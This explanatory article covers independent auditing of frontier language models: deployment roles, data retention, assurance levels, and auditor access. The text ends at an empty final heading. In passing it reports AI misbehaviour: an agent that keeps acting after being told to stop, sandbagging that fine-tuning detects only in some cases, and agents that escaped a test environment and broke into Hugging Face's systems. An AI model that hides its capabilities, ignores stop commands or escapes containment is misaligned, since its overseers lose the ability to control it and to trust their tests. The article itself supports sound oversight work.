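# Independent Oversight and Accountability for Deployed Language Models

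## Who builds, deploys and checks a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a company sets by training the model on huge quantities of writing and then adjusting it with further examples and feedback. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides how to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop some of the best-known frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

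Overseeing language models involves checking whether they are safe enough to use and deciding who is accountable when they contribute to harm. Both are harder than for single-purpose software. The developer and the buyer of a tool that only scores loan applications can foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with general-purpose AI, which involves more companies in more specialised roles, with less clear boundaries between them.

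### From developer to user

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the model through a service called Bedrock. A hypothetical insurer rents the model there, writes instructions for answering questions about claims, connects it to the policy records and puts the resulting assistant on its website, where a policyholder types in a question. In this example, Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the host and the policyholder is the user. The insurer is the deployer, the company or public body that puts a model to use in a product or service for others.

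Anthropic has the most influence over the model in general, because it decided what the model should refuse to do and can train a replacement. But it can see almost nothing of this conversation, because AWS runs its own copy of each developer's software in accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the answers.

AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, according to *Data retention*, a page of AWS's technical documentation. Anthropic does not see the text, but it still influences what happens downstream through its terms, which make human review a condition of access. The insurer has to turn on this retention setting. If it wants AWS to keep nothing, Bedrock blocks its requests to the model unless it qualifies for an exemption. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches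 of its own rules or the developer's. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for whatever it and its end users put into the model and get out of it.

The insurer can read the conversations if it chooses to store them. It can rewrite the assistant's instructions, cut off its access to the policy records, block a user or shut the assistant down. It cannot inspect how Anthropic trained the model. It is also not entirely free to switch models, because *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. The policyholder sees the answers and can ask something else or stop asking.

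A deployer can also bypass the cloud company and connect directly to the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer then usually sees more. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and it exempts only customers it has approved. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for customers who want OpenAI to retain nothing. Software looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and reports only their category and severity to OpenAI, while the customer keeps the text and gets the full alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, told business customers they must accept 30 days of retention to use its most capable models.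 Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, AWS documented a setting that allowed it to share customers' text with developers who required it. By late November, AWS described that setting as a legacy option and said it does not share such text. Working out who could have spotted a problem therefore requires the terms that were in force when the problem occurred.

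European law divides the roles differently. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its authority. The insurer, with its own-brand assistant, may well be both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, turned these definitions into rules for classifying real cases. An employer that runs a system on its staff counts as the deployer, and a developer that leaks what its users typed counts as the deployer of that processing. On this reading, a company's role depends on what it did in a particular incident and can change from one incident to the next.

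### Fine-tuned models and downloadable weights

Suppose the insurer picks a model that it is allowed to train further, and trains it on thousands of its own past letters. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights and can weaken the developer's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. The developer's test results then describe a slightly different model from the one the insurer is using.

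Under the EU AI Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can legally become its provider. If the new purpose moves the system into the Act's "high-risk" class, which carries stricter duties, the original provider must cooperate with the new one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far for outside audits of frontier AI companies, counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends what a frontier model can do, but not if it merely hosts its customers' fine-tuning. Both tests depend on judgments of degree, so companies can dispute their status after something has gone wrong.

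The chain is quite different when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model. AWS's guidance to customers notes that a standalone copy of R1 processes data locally, apart from DeepSeek's own data collection. AWS gives companies tools to restrict their staff's use of DeepSeek models, but these tools do not cover copies that somebody imports or runs directly on a rented machine. DeepSeek cannot recall a copy or see who is using it for what. But any researcher can download the model and test it without asking permission. Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal for models with unpublished weights, and they consider only part of it relevant to models with published weights.

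### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm. Axios published an example that an OpenAI manager gave reporters, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question, but the two together might indicate that someone is preparing a cyberattack.

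A malfunction is harm that the model causes through its own error or through behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI describes, for example, an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

Whether a harm comes from misuse or malfunction affects what to look for and whom to ask. Misuse involves a wrongdoer, and the dispute about the companies is whether they made the harm too easy or should have noticed it. The evidence may be spread across several conversations or accounts, which is why the dispute over retention matters so much. With a malfunction, the main questions are how the developer trained and tested the model and what the deployer gave it access to. Some harms fit neither category well. Brundage and colleagues put emotional dependence on chatbots and the facilitation of self-harm in a separate category.

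### The vocabulary of checking

Checks on a language model can be compared to checks on a company's accounts. In an internal review, the firm's finance staff go over the books before anyone else sees them. In a customer's check, a bank considering a loan to the firm may look through the books for its own purposes. In a third-party audit, an outside accounting firm examines the books and publishes an opinion that strangers can rely on.

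All three have counterparts for language models. The developer tests its model before release. The insurer tries a few hundred awkward questions on its assistant before putting it on the website. An independent auditor examines the developer's claims and practices. The insurer's check is worth doing, but it covers only one use of the model and reveals little about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that even a formal audit of a company like the insurer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model the company builds on.

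Several other terms circulate, and people often use them loosely.

| Term | In company accounts | For a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Counting the stock in one warehouse | A test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold |
| Audit | An accounting firm's opinion on the annual accounts | An outside examination of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion |
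| Certification | A certificate that the bookkeeping system meets a published standard | A formal statement by an outside body that a model or company meets a standard |
| Accreditation | The registration that allows a firm to audit listed companies | Formal recognition that an auditor or certifying body is competent and impartial |
| Government inspection | A visit from a tax inspector who can demand records | An examination by officials with legal powers to obtain evidence |

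The first two rows cause the most confusion. An evaluation may supply evidence for an audit, but an outsider who runs tests has not necessarily checked the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a kind of outside assessment called "supplementation", in which specialists design a test in their own field or provide extra help during a busy period. A developer can truthfully call this useful work external testing, but the specialists are evaluators, not auditors. Audits also differ, and Brundage and colleagues propose grading them by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

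The last row also needs careful reading, because officials can examine a model without having the power to make its developer submit it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the US government can vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, Newsday reported.

### What oversight has to settle

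Any oversight scheme has to specify what counts as good enough, who checks the model and with what powers, and who is accountable for harm.

An auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. Accountants can use standards that many companies share, but shared standards for language models are still at an early stage, and the criteria often come from a safety policy that the developer wrote for itself. An auditor can confirm that a company followed such a policy without showing that the policy was adequate.

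The recent American record on checking language models is mixed. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. Illinois has gone further and requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*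 describes.

The main difficulty in deciding who is responsible for a failure is the number of parties involved. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single party sees how the whole system works, so putting the full burden on one makes it liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. Software companies have also sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who lacked the means to do it, according to evidence cited in *Regulating AI Agents*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording which company controls each layer of a system and making that company liable for failures there. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends assigning duties before deployment, from approving a launch to compensating people after an accident. Both proposals still leave a legal choice between negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict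 liability, which does not.

An audit cannot make that choice. It produces information that courts, regulators, customers or the public then have to use. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes this point about AI audits in general.

### Why publication is not enough

Developers already publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's tests and risks. Brundage and colleagues want more disclosure, but they give several reasons why it would not be enough to simply make developers publish what they know and let everyone judge.

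Some of the relevant facts should stay secret. A detailed account of how a safeguard works also shows people how to break it, and developers already withhold their analyses of how someone might use a model to help make biological or chemical weapons. Developers never release some models, so outsiders who test only the public products will miss them.

The information developers do publish is hard to interpret. A test score means little without the test conditions, which system cards often omit. Readers cannot tell whether the developer softened a bad result or left it out. The insurer's purchasing department is unlikely to work this out on its own.

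The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money by releasing models and decides whether they are safe to release. This puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. The problem remains even if one developer is scrupulous, because a careless competitor can publish the same assurances at lower cost and buyers have no good way to tell the two apart.

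In other industries, someone other than the seller makes this judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts as examples. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, so the paper slightly overstates the case when it says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But developers took part in the government tests voluntarily, and most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer.

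So only people with a stake in the conclusion have the best information. Brundage and colleagues propose letting independent auditors see confidential material under strict terms and publish their conclusions. Governments would set minimum requirements for the auditors and penalise negligent ones. Several members of the group work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake too. That does not weaken their argument, which rests on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

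It is less certain whether outside checks would work well in practice. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001, and collapsed as a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that tests of language models often fail to measure what their designers want. The center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

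## What an audit examines and how much confidence it gives

### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a contract that sets which risks the auditor will examine, in which models or parts of the company, and over what period. A developer can narrow the scope to almost nothing at this stage without lying. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen it if they find something worrying. They would have auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence, though a single audit may cover only some of these.

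The auditor also needs criteria, which state in advance what evidence would be good enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the tests and pass marks before anyone knows the results, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.

An auditor can't check a general assurance that a model is safe, so the developer has to break it down into specific claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. An auditor can check what supports each claim and work out how much of the overall conclusion would still hold if that claim were false.

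An audit also depends on the evidence the auditor sees. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received sample data from the company's tests and an unredacted draft of a critique by an Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, but the method is good because a company will find it harder to disown an assumption it has confirmed in writing. For a later review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

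Private documents can include uncertainty that public ones leave out. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two.

The auditor may also rerun some of the developer's tests and add new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that reruns often expose coding errors, or scores that shift when a question's wording changes slightly. Interviews matter because documents describe how a company means to work, which may differ from what its staff do. A checklist may require two signatures before a release, for example, but only the people who sign it know whether they read what they are signing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having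 audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Chiodo thinks a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none.

The developer should see the draft findings so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the developer's objections on record, along with the auditor's replies. In practice, developers have had more power. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* received a draft a week ahead for notice, not approval, but they could redact non-public information about themselves or withdraw at any point. Anthropic could veto the whole of another METR review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section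 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it did not do so and cut nothing. When developers hold a veto, readers cannot tell whether other reviews were blocked, or how many.

The final report should give the audit's scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. If the company withheld information without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable inference, as financial auditors do. The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

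Follow-up is an easily forgotten part of an audit. METR (2026) published original and updated versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. It promised to publish a third version if anything in the revised text materially affected its opinion.

### Model, system or company

An auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or the whole company. Each choice leaves something out.

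An audit of a model covers what the model can do and what it refuses to do, but leaves out everything built around it, including its instructions, filters, tools and user monitoring. These can raise or lower the risk. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when an agent splits the job into harmless-looking steps. A model with alarming abilities may do little damage if the controls around it are good.

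An audit of a deployed system covers its surroundings too, but only for one product. Frontier developers also run research models, previews for selected partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything they sell. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor gives the best-behaved product a clean report and readers take it as a verdict on the company.

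*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. An outsider testing the public chatbot during those months could have found every filter working.

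Testing a product also reveals little about the security of the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the product's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen, and they suspect there are more. Product tests do not show who decides on a release, what that person stands to gain from it, or whether anyone can block it.

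Their answer is to audit the whole company, covering its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware is included because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. If a company has more computing than it can account for, it may have a model it has not disclosed. They concede that an audit this broad is hard to carry out. An auditor who tries to examine everything in a few weeks will examine most of it badly. A narrower audit is still useful if its conclusion specifies what was examined, such as one version of one product, and does not comment on the company's reputation.

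### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance by how much work supports an opinion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Access | Duration | Taken on trust | What could still be hidden | Recommended for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about its training and practices | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
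| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Months at least | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; long-running or sophisticated fraud | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware | Nobody yet; research and pilots |
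| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Nobody yet; research and pilots |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, and an AAL-2 audit can also catch a developer that reports only its best test results. Neither level offers much protection against a company that sets out to deceive. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking each other's developers.

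A high assurance level means that the auditor has strong grounds for the audit's conclusions, whether or not they favor the developer. An auditor could spend three years inside a company and conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They suggested, as an example, that "the most advanced" companies could be those that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available.

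They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum, which is a modest demand. They acknowledge that some other fields would not count work at this level as an audit, but they include it because it is better than a developer's word alone. They regard METR's 2025 sabotage review as one of the first examples. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues probably would not qualify even for AAL-1, which normally involves testing the model, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. To their credit, they disclose this reliance in the opening lines and call the work "relatively lightweight".

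One weakness of the scheme, which its designers could probably fix, is that each level combines access, time and method in a way that real audits may not match. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. An auditor with that much access but only three weeks to use it would not fit neatly into any row of the table. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches, and until someone defines them more precisely, readers should consider what the auditor did as well as the grade.

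### Following a policy and having a good one

A developer's safety framework usually names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model crosses a threshold. An auditor can check whether the developer complied with its framework or, as a separate task, judge whether the framework is adequate.

Suppose a framework requires a filter that blocks 95% of a set of dangerous questions. To check compliance, the auditor finds out whether the developer ran the test, reported the score honestly, and held back the release until the filter passed. To judge adequacy, the auditor has to ask whether 95% is enough when an attacker can phrase the same question twenty ways, and whether the test questions resemble anything an attacker would ask.

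Checking compliance and judging danger can also lead to different findings about the same models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A compliance check would have concentrated on the threshold, which a reviewer judging only the danger might not have mentioned. Readers needed both findings, because a warning threshold is no use if a company can pass it without noticing.

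Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's August report lists changes since its previous risk report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since a threshold written before any model came near it may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But an auditor who checks only compliance has to accept whichever version is in force.

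Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, using regulations and industry best practice as criteria alongside the company's own policy. Auditors have little to measure against in the second job, because existing laws generally require a developer to have a policy but often specify in little detail what it must achieve. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and leave private institutions to find efficient ways of staying below it.

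Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes more science than exists. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor who calls that risk low is giving an expert opinion, and Cotra worries that safety standards cannot develop from opinions whose evidence stays hidden. This is a serious objection to letting auditors certify that a company has solved the loss-of-control problem. It is a much weaker objection to having them check whether a filter was switched on, since that takes access and time but no new science.

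### An example: help with a biological weapon

A developer might claim that its safeguards stop users from getting serious help with a biological weapon. Most of the terms in that claim need defining. "Serious help" might mean more help than a determined person could get from textbooks. "Users" might include contractors and staff. "Stop" might mean blocking every attempt, or slowing attempts so much that most people give up.

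The tests need the same scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. The developer should identify the steps where people usually get stuck, such as particular laboratory procedures, and a reviewer should then check that the questions cover those steps at the right difficulty.

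At AAL-1, the auditor would ask for API access to the model with its filters on and off, an overview of the safeguards, the developer's test results, and a written statement that the tested version matches the one on sale. Biologists would spend a few weeks testing the model with their own unpublished questions, first with the filters off to learn how much serious help it can give, and then with the filters on to try to bypass them. If they could not bypass the filters, the auditor could sign a statement that a competent team, working for three weeks, found no way to get serious help from this version with the safeguards in force on those dates. The statement would have to add that the auditor relied on the company's claims for everything else.

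At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's own tests, read the records of the release decision, review past incidents and confirm that customers are getting the model the auditor tested. The audit's conclusion could then also cover the developer's conduct, for example that it reported its tests fairly and followed its release procedure this time.

An AAL-3 auditor would instead start with a list of every route by which anyone, including contractors, partners and employees, can reach any model able to give such help. The auditor would check the company's computing records for routes missing from the list. For each route, the auditor would ask when the filters were off, for how long and who approved it.

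The auditor would also want the enforcement files. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An auditor would want to know how the company spotted these users, how much information the model had already given them, and whether a search of older conversations finds others the company missed.

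After a year or more of this, the auditor could sign a much stronger statement: that every route to a dangerous model had safeguards except the routes listed, that specialists who knew exactly how the filters worked still could not get serious help, and that the auditor would notice quickly if any of this changed. Even this would not guarantee that no user will ever get such help, because someone may invent a new way around the filters next month.

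An AAL-1 audit of the public product would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's contractor gap. An AAL-2 audit could have found it if the sample included the contractors' system or somebody mentioned it in an interview. An AAL-3 auditor with records for every route should have found it within days.

### Why results expire

An audit describes a company and its products as they were on certain dates. METR's November 2026 review assessed the models as they were on July 15, nearly four months earlier. In that time, a developer can retrain a model, connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter or switch some customers to a different version, often without changing the product's name.

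In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also works for Anthropic as an evaluator, repeatedly tests the same models on the same 542 biology prompts. Some of the prompts are hazardous enough that a model should refuse them for general users, and it should answer the others.

| Model | What SecureBio measured | Earlier run | Later run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
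| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October 2026) | About 80% (early November 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Acceptable prompts answered | 37.3% (October 29, 2026) | 56.7% (November 5, 2026) |

In all three cases, SecureBio traced the change to blocks by a filter outside the model. An auditor who had examined only the weights would have had no reason to repeat the audit, even though the product's behaviour changed by as much as 28 percentage points. These numbers are limited because refusing a list of written prompts is easier than resisting a skilled attacker, but they do show that a launch-day result can be wrong within weeks, in either direction.

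Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product. It should also define which changes are big enough to require a new review. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes, and automated tests would check for unannounced ones. When a condition failed, the certificate would carry a flag or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed the change.

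Different parts of the company need to be audited on different timetables. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, return after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the API's daily behaviour. Companies with information security certificates already have to maintain their controls between visits. An aviation company has to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements, and language models change much more often than aircraft makers do.

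Deciding what counts as a material change remains an unsolved problem. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on an equivalent for AI. The drop in Grok 4.7's refusals should clearly trigger a review of a claim about biological weapons. The change to Opus 5.5 probably should not, because it kept refusing about 99% of the hazardous prompts and only became more helpful with the rest. If a scheme suspended certificates every time a developer adjusted a filter, buyers would soon ignore the suspensions.

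### When outside assessment is worth the trouble

The Frontier Model Forum takes a more selective view in its 2025 paper, recommending outside assessment "where appropriate" and letting developers choose the time and depth most likely to yield useful results. The Forum considers such assessment most valuable when a model is approaching or has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the expertise. For a model far below the thresholds, it considers that a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough. For a model closer to them, it would add assessors who use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.

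The reasoning behind this is sensible. Few organisations can do the work well, and each assessment takes time and exposes sensitive information. Using those experts to assess a small, weak model is wasteful. The Forum also excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its paper, so it is not arguing against routine audits as such.

As a general rule for oversight, though, the Forum's approach has a weakness, because the developer decides how close a model is to the threshold and therefore whether outsiders should examine it closely. In its November review, METR assessed that judgement by Anthropic and was not convinced it was right. Many failures also have little to do with how capable the newest model is. Anthropic's filters were off for contractors because of how the company ran its operations, and a developer that does not know about such a gap has no reason to invite anyone to look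 for it. The Forum acknowledges that document reviews show the intended design and may miss later deterioration.

Routine audits would deal with both problems, because they would happen whether or not the developer saw a need. But they could become a formality, as Brundage and colleagues themselves worry, and replacing a few thorough assessments with many shallow ones would be a mistake. The best arrangement is probably to audit every frontier developer regularly, include an independent check on how close its models are to the thresholds, and spend most of the experts' time on the companies nearest to them. This is similar to recommending AAL-1 for everyone and AAL-2 for the leaders. The remaining dispute is whether a developer should be able to decide that it does not need an audit in a given year.

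The companies have made some progress since the Forum's paper. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. In December, the six companies behind the White House accord went further and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

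## What access auditors need and what testing can prove

An auditor can only check what the developer lets it see. In the first outside audits of leading language models, auditors mostly had what researchers call black-box access, meaning they could send questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explained why this was too little in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

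*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access, but only as a minimum. Such access gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, and much of the later work has been about how to give auditors deeper access safely. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny, as well as a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those in use.

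Auditors also need time. A European code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. If testing takes longer, though, the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the testers assess the wrong version.

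### Seven forms of access

Anyone with an account can test the public product and see how it behaves today. Such testing doesn't show what the model could do with its safeguards off, and it happens too late to affect the release. Limits on the number of requests can also leave the tester with too small a sample. The added risk to the developer is low, since customers have the same access, although a competitor can use large numbers of its answers to train an imitation of the model.

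Auditors can test a version without safeguards to measure how much help someone could get after breaking through the protections. Comparing it with the public product also shows how much the protections reduce that help. But this version will also help a dishonest tester, or anyone who steals a password to it, plan a cyberattack.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may show customers only a summary. The full text is useful to rivals as training material, but it also helps testers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. Testers can't rely on it completely, because it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

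An auditor with fine-tuning access can look for hidden abilities. A model may have picked up a dangerous ability early in training and later learned not to display it, and fine-tuning can bring it back. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. Fine-tuning doesn't dependably catch a model that hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers judged one of five models correctly without training access and two of five with it. The main risk is that the tester creates a dangerous version of the model and a method for making another.

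Access to the weights and internals lets an auditor study the model's calculations as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester might find no flattery in many conversations. An auditor with access to the internals can check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from that state, this is much better evidence than the conversations that the model doesn't flatter them, though a weak classifier could miss a real difference.

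If auditors are given access to a model's weights, someone could copy them. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network. But auditors don't need their own copy, and Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their analyses on the developer's servers or work in a secure room at its offices. They also say that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

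Auditors can learn things from training and deployment records that no test of the model can show, such as what data it was trained on, whether test questions leaked into that data, and when a filter was off. Outside researchers have searched widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. But training records could show a competitor how to build a similar model, and deployment logs contain conversations with people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Removing names only partly protects their privacy, since people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. If a customer has arranged for the developer to retain nothing, the auditor will have no log to read.

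Finally, auditors can get access to staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, usually inside the developer's offices. The evaluators could then find out whether the company monitors all of its own AI agents and what happens after an alert. If the developer refused a request, it would have to give a reason. Evaluators might pick up secrets by accident and carry them to their next client. Possible remedies include supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

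Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its argument on an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

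Auditors' access has varied a lot so far. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

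### How much access is enough

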